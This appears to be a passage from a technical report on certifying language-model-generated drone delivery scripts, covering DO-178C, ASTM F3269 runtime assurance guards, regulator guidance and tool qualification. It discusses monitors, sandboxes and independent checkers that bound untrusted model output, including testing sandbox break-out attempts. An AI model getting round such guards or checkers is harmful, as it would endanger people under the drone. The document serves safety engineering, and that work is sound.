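*Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes the use of language models at an earlier stage, to draft software requirements for projects under DO-178C. This could save a lot of effort, but a mistake in a requirement spreads to the code, tests and proofs. A person who knows the aircraft should review the requirements before anyone relies on them.

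### Code written for each mission

AeroGen can write a script in about a minute, but nobody can trace, review and test it to DO-178C's standard before the parcel is due. Each order needs a new script, so this work would have to be repeated every time.

The closest rules in the FAA's circular concern *field-loadable software*, which an operator can install without removing the equipment, and *user-modifiable software*, which the operator may change within set limits. Field-loadable software needs protection against corruption and partial loading, a verifiable part number, and a mechanism that prevents accidental loading in flight. A script sent before take-off could meet these requirements, but sending a new one during flight is harder to reconcile with a rule that treats in-flight loading as a hazard.

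The rule for user-modifiable software is stricter. Developers must build the modifiable part to at least the level that the safety assessment assigns to it, and a freshly generated script has no evidence for any level from A to D. The operator's best option is to show that the script belongs at Level E because even the worst script can't cause harm. The evidence then has to come from parts that stay the same between missions:

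- The **command library** is ordinary fixed software, so engineers can verify it like any other.
- The **checker** has to reject scripts that break the limits on the current map.
- The **runtime guard** has to keep the drone safe when the script, the checker or the map is wrong.

An operator might argue instead that a script is data. A pilot who types waypoints into a navigation computer doesn't have to certify her flight plan under DO-178C. The argument is reasonable for PEACE's typed plans but much weaker for a Python program with its own loops and conditions.

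### The standard for runtime assurance

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269), published in 2021 by the international standards organisation ASTM, covers the guard. It replaced a 2017 edition, and ASTM still listed it as active in March 2026. The standard uses the term *complex function* for anything that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance. This can include machine learning, a commercial component or a human pilot, and a generated script clearly fits the definition too.

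The monitor, switch and recovery function in F3269 correspond to the parts of the guard on the farmer's drone. The standard adds an *input manager*, which checks that measurements are in range and consistent with each other before the guard uses them. A range check would have caught the autopilot's reported battery charge of 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The designer also has to set the *predefined bounds*, which the aircraft must never cross, and the *trigger threshold*, where the recovery function takes over. The threshold has to leave enough room for the whole recovery, including delays. If a drone needs 21 metres to stop and must stay 5 metres from any wall, the threshold has to be at least 26 metres from the wall.

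The guard works only where the monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it. F3269 expresses this with sets:

*D*_RTA = (*D*_RF1 ∪ *D*_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (*D*_M1 ∪ *D*_M2 ∪ …)

Each *D*_RF contains the situations that one recovery function can handle, and each *D*_M contains the situations in which one monitor detects misbehaviour. If the recovery functions work in 90 per cent of the delivery area and the monitors work in 80 per cent, the guard, which needs both, covers between 70 and 80 per cent. The designer must ensure that the drone uses the guard only inside the covered part. A lake with no landing site in reach is outside that part, even if the sensors are good.

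The level of evidence required for the guard's components depends on the hazard that the complex function could cause. If a bad script could kill someone, the guard has to be verified to the rigorous standard that the script can't meet.

F3269 also recommends that designers not use a guard as a substitute for a well-designed complex function. Because this is only a recommendation ("should"), a designer could ignore it and still comply, but that would be a mistake, because a guard that is needed more often will fail on more flights. A guard that fails once in 10,000 activations would fail once in 10 million flights if the scripts needed it once in 1,000 flights, but once in 10,000 flights if poor scripts needed it on every flight.

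Compliance with F3269 is not approval by an authority. ASTM states that when its committee wrote the standard, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless see runtime assurance as a near-term path to certification. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the standard's second edition in *ASTM F3269*. One of the five authors worked at the FAA, which indicates interest from the regulator but doesn't commit it to anything. Harris lists certification pathways for his guarded drone as future work.

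### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA wrote it to respond to the European Union's AI Act and to serve as a general framework for aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that learn from data and either assist people (Level 1) or work together with them (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular branches of aviation.

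A model that drafts a script for a person to approve could plausibly fall under EASA's proposed Level 1 or 2. A service that turns an order into a flight without human involvement probably goes beyond both. Operators of either system can't rely on EASA's proposals for approval until they become rules.

In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA calls for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. Such evidence would be hard to produce for a model that accepts any instruction, but easier if the operator narrows the function to, say, delivering up to three parcels in a mapped area.

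The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out the agency's plans for developing methods of assurance. AIN's *FAA Sets Interim AI Policy Agency Personnel* (2025) reports that FAA personnel may not cite generative AI as direct evidence for a decision. The underlying notice, the FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services*, applies to employees and contractors, so it sets no requirement for drone manufacturers. Still, it would be odd if the agency accepted generative AI as direct evidence from an applicant when its own staff may not cite it that way.

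Drones also have their own software standard, F3201. According to ASTM's *Revision of F3201-24 Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software* (2025), a revision began in March 2025 to support flights beyond the operator's line of sight, which is how delivery drones normally fly.

### A safety argument for the delivery drone

Applicants often organise their evidence as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about the whole system. For the delivery drone, the top claim could be: "In the approved area and weather, with any script that the checker accepts, the drone hits nothing, enters no forbidden zone and keeps its range reserve, with at most one violation in 100,000 flights." It needs these sub-claims:

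| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts act only through the command library | sandbox, allow-list, attempts to break out | attacks that the testers didn't think of |
| Library commands work as documented | traced requirements, reviews, coverage | faulty sensor readings |
| The checker rejects routes that break a limit | proof of its rules, tests with faulty scripts | outdated map |
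| Scripts rarely activate the guard | simulated flights from many orders, flight logs | a new model may behave differently |
| The guard detects unmapped obstacles in time | timing analysis, staged encounters | thin or unusual obstacles |
| Every recovery ends safely | proof, flight tests, surveyed landing sites | occupied landing site |
| The operator flies only in approved conditions | locked settings, weather records | human error |

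Only the fourth sub-claim depends on how well the language model writes scripts. The operator would need to measure that performance again after changing models, but could keep the rest of the argument unchanged.

The weakest part is probably the detection of unmapped obstacles, such as the crane and the cable that Amazon's drones hit. Suppose a drone meets a dangerous unmapped obstacle once in 1,000 flights and the guard misses one in 100 of these obstacles. That causes one collision in 100,000 flights, which is the most that the top claim allows from all failures combined.

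Demonstrating even a miss rate of no more than one in 100 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 encounters without a miss. That many encounters would take around 300,000 flights in normal service, so the operator has to stage them. The staged obstacles must include cables, cranes and other objects that the drone will meet in service, or the result won't apply to them.

The argument can also show that a mission is too ambitious. The delivery to A and B leaves no spare range, so a checker that requires a 100-metre allowance for detours rejects the order before take-off.

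The top claim in the safety case doesn't cover whether customers receive their parcels. A failed shampoo delivery is a matter between the customer and the company. But if the drone is carrying a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest, a script that flies it to the wrong house could lead to that person's death, so the script's correctness becomes part of the safety case.

### Can a language model be a verification tool?

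The checker in this argument is also software and can fail. Under DO-178C, a development tool needs *qualification* if it automates or replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. In the FAA's table, a tool that can introduce errors into the flight software needs TQL-1 for Level A software and TQL-4 for Level D. A tool that can only miss errors usually needs TQL-5, but if engineers also use the tool's results to justify skipping other work, it needs TQL-4 for software at Levels A and B.

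A model that writes code doesn't need qualification if engineers fully verify its output, but a model that approves code on its own would. The checker for a delivery service runs before every flight instead of during development, so an authority might treat it as part of the drone system and set stricter requirements.

There is a reasonable case for allowing a model to do this. TQL-5 mainly concerns whether a tool meets its stated requirements in use, so the developer doesn't need to explain every parameter. An applicant could freeze one version of a model, give it a narrow task and measure its errors on thousands of labelled scripts. Human reviewers also miss errors, and few companies measure how often. Unlike an SMT solver, a model can also compare a script with a sentence in ordinary language.

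The case against is currently stronger. Engineers can often argue from a conventional tool's design that it will treat untested inputs like the tested ones, but they have no comparable argument for a language model. The false acceptance rates measured for AeroEval's and CLG's judges are also high. If the model runs on a provider's servers, an update can make earlier measurements obsolete.

Zheng and colleagues would keep language models outside the *trusted computing base*, the set of components that must work correctly for the assurance to hold. They treat a monitor or safety rule written by a model as a proposal until an independent checker has validated it. They cite *translation validation*, which checks each translated program against its source instead of proving the whole translator correct.

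Conventional tools also make mistakes, so they can benefit from the same approach. If a solver produces a proof that a much smaller program can check, the applicant can qualify only the small program, and not the solver or the language model.

Engineers can still use a language model to look for faults without qualifying it. If the model reports that a script would fly the aircraft through a building, an engineer can run the script to check. If it reports no faults, the engineer has nothing comparable to check, so the model's approval shouldn't replace any other step. The hardest thing to check is whether a specification matches what the customer meant. No solver can prove this, so a person should confirm the specification before take-off if a mistake in the delivery could kill someone.
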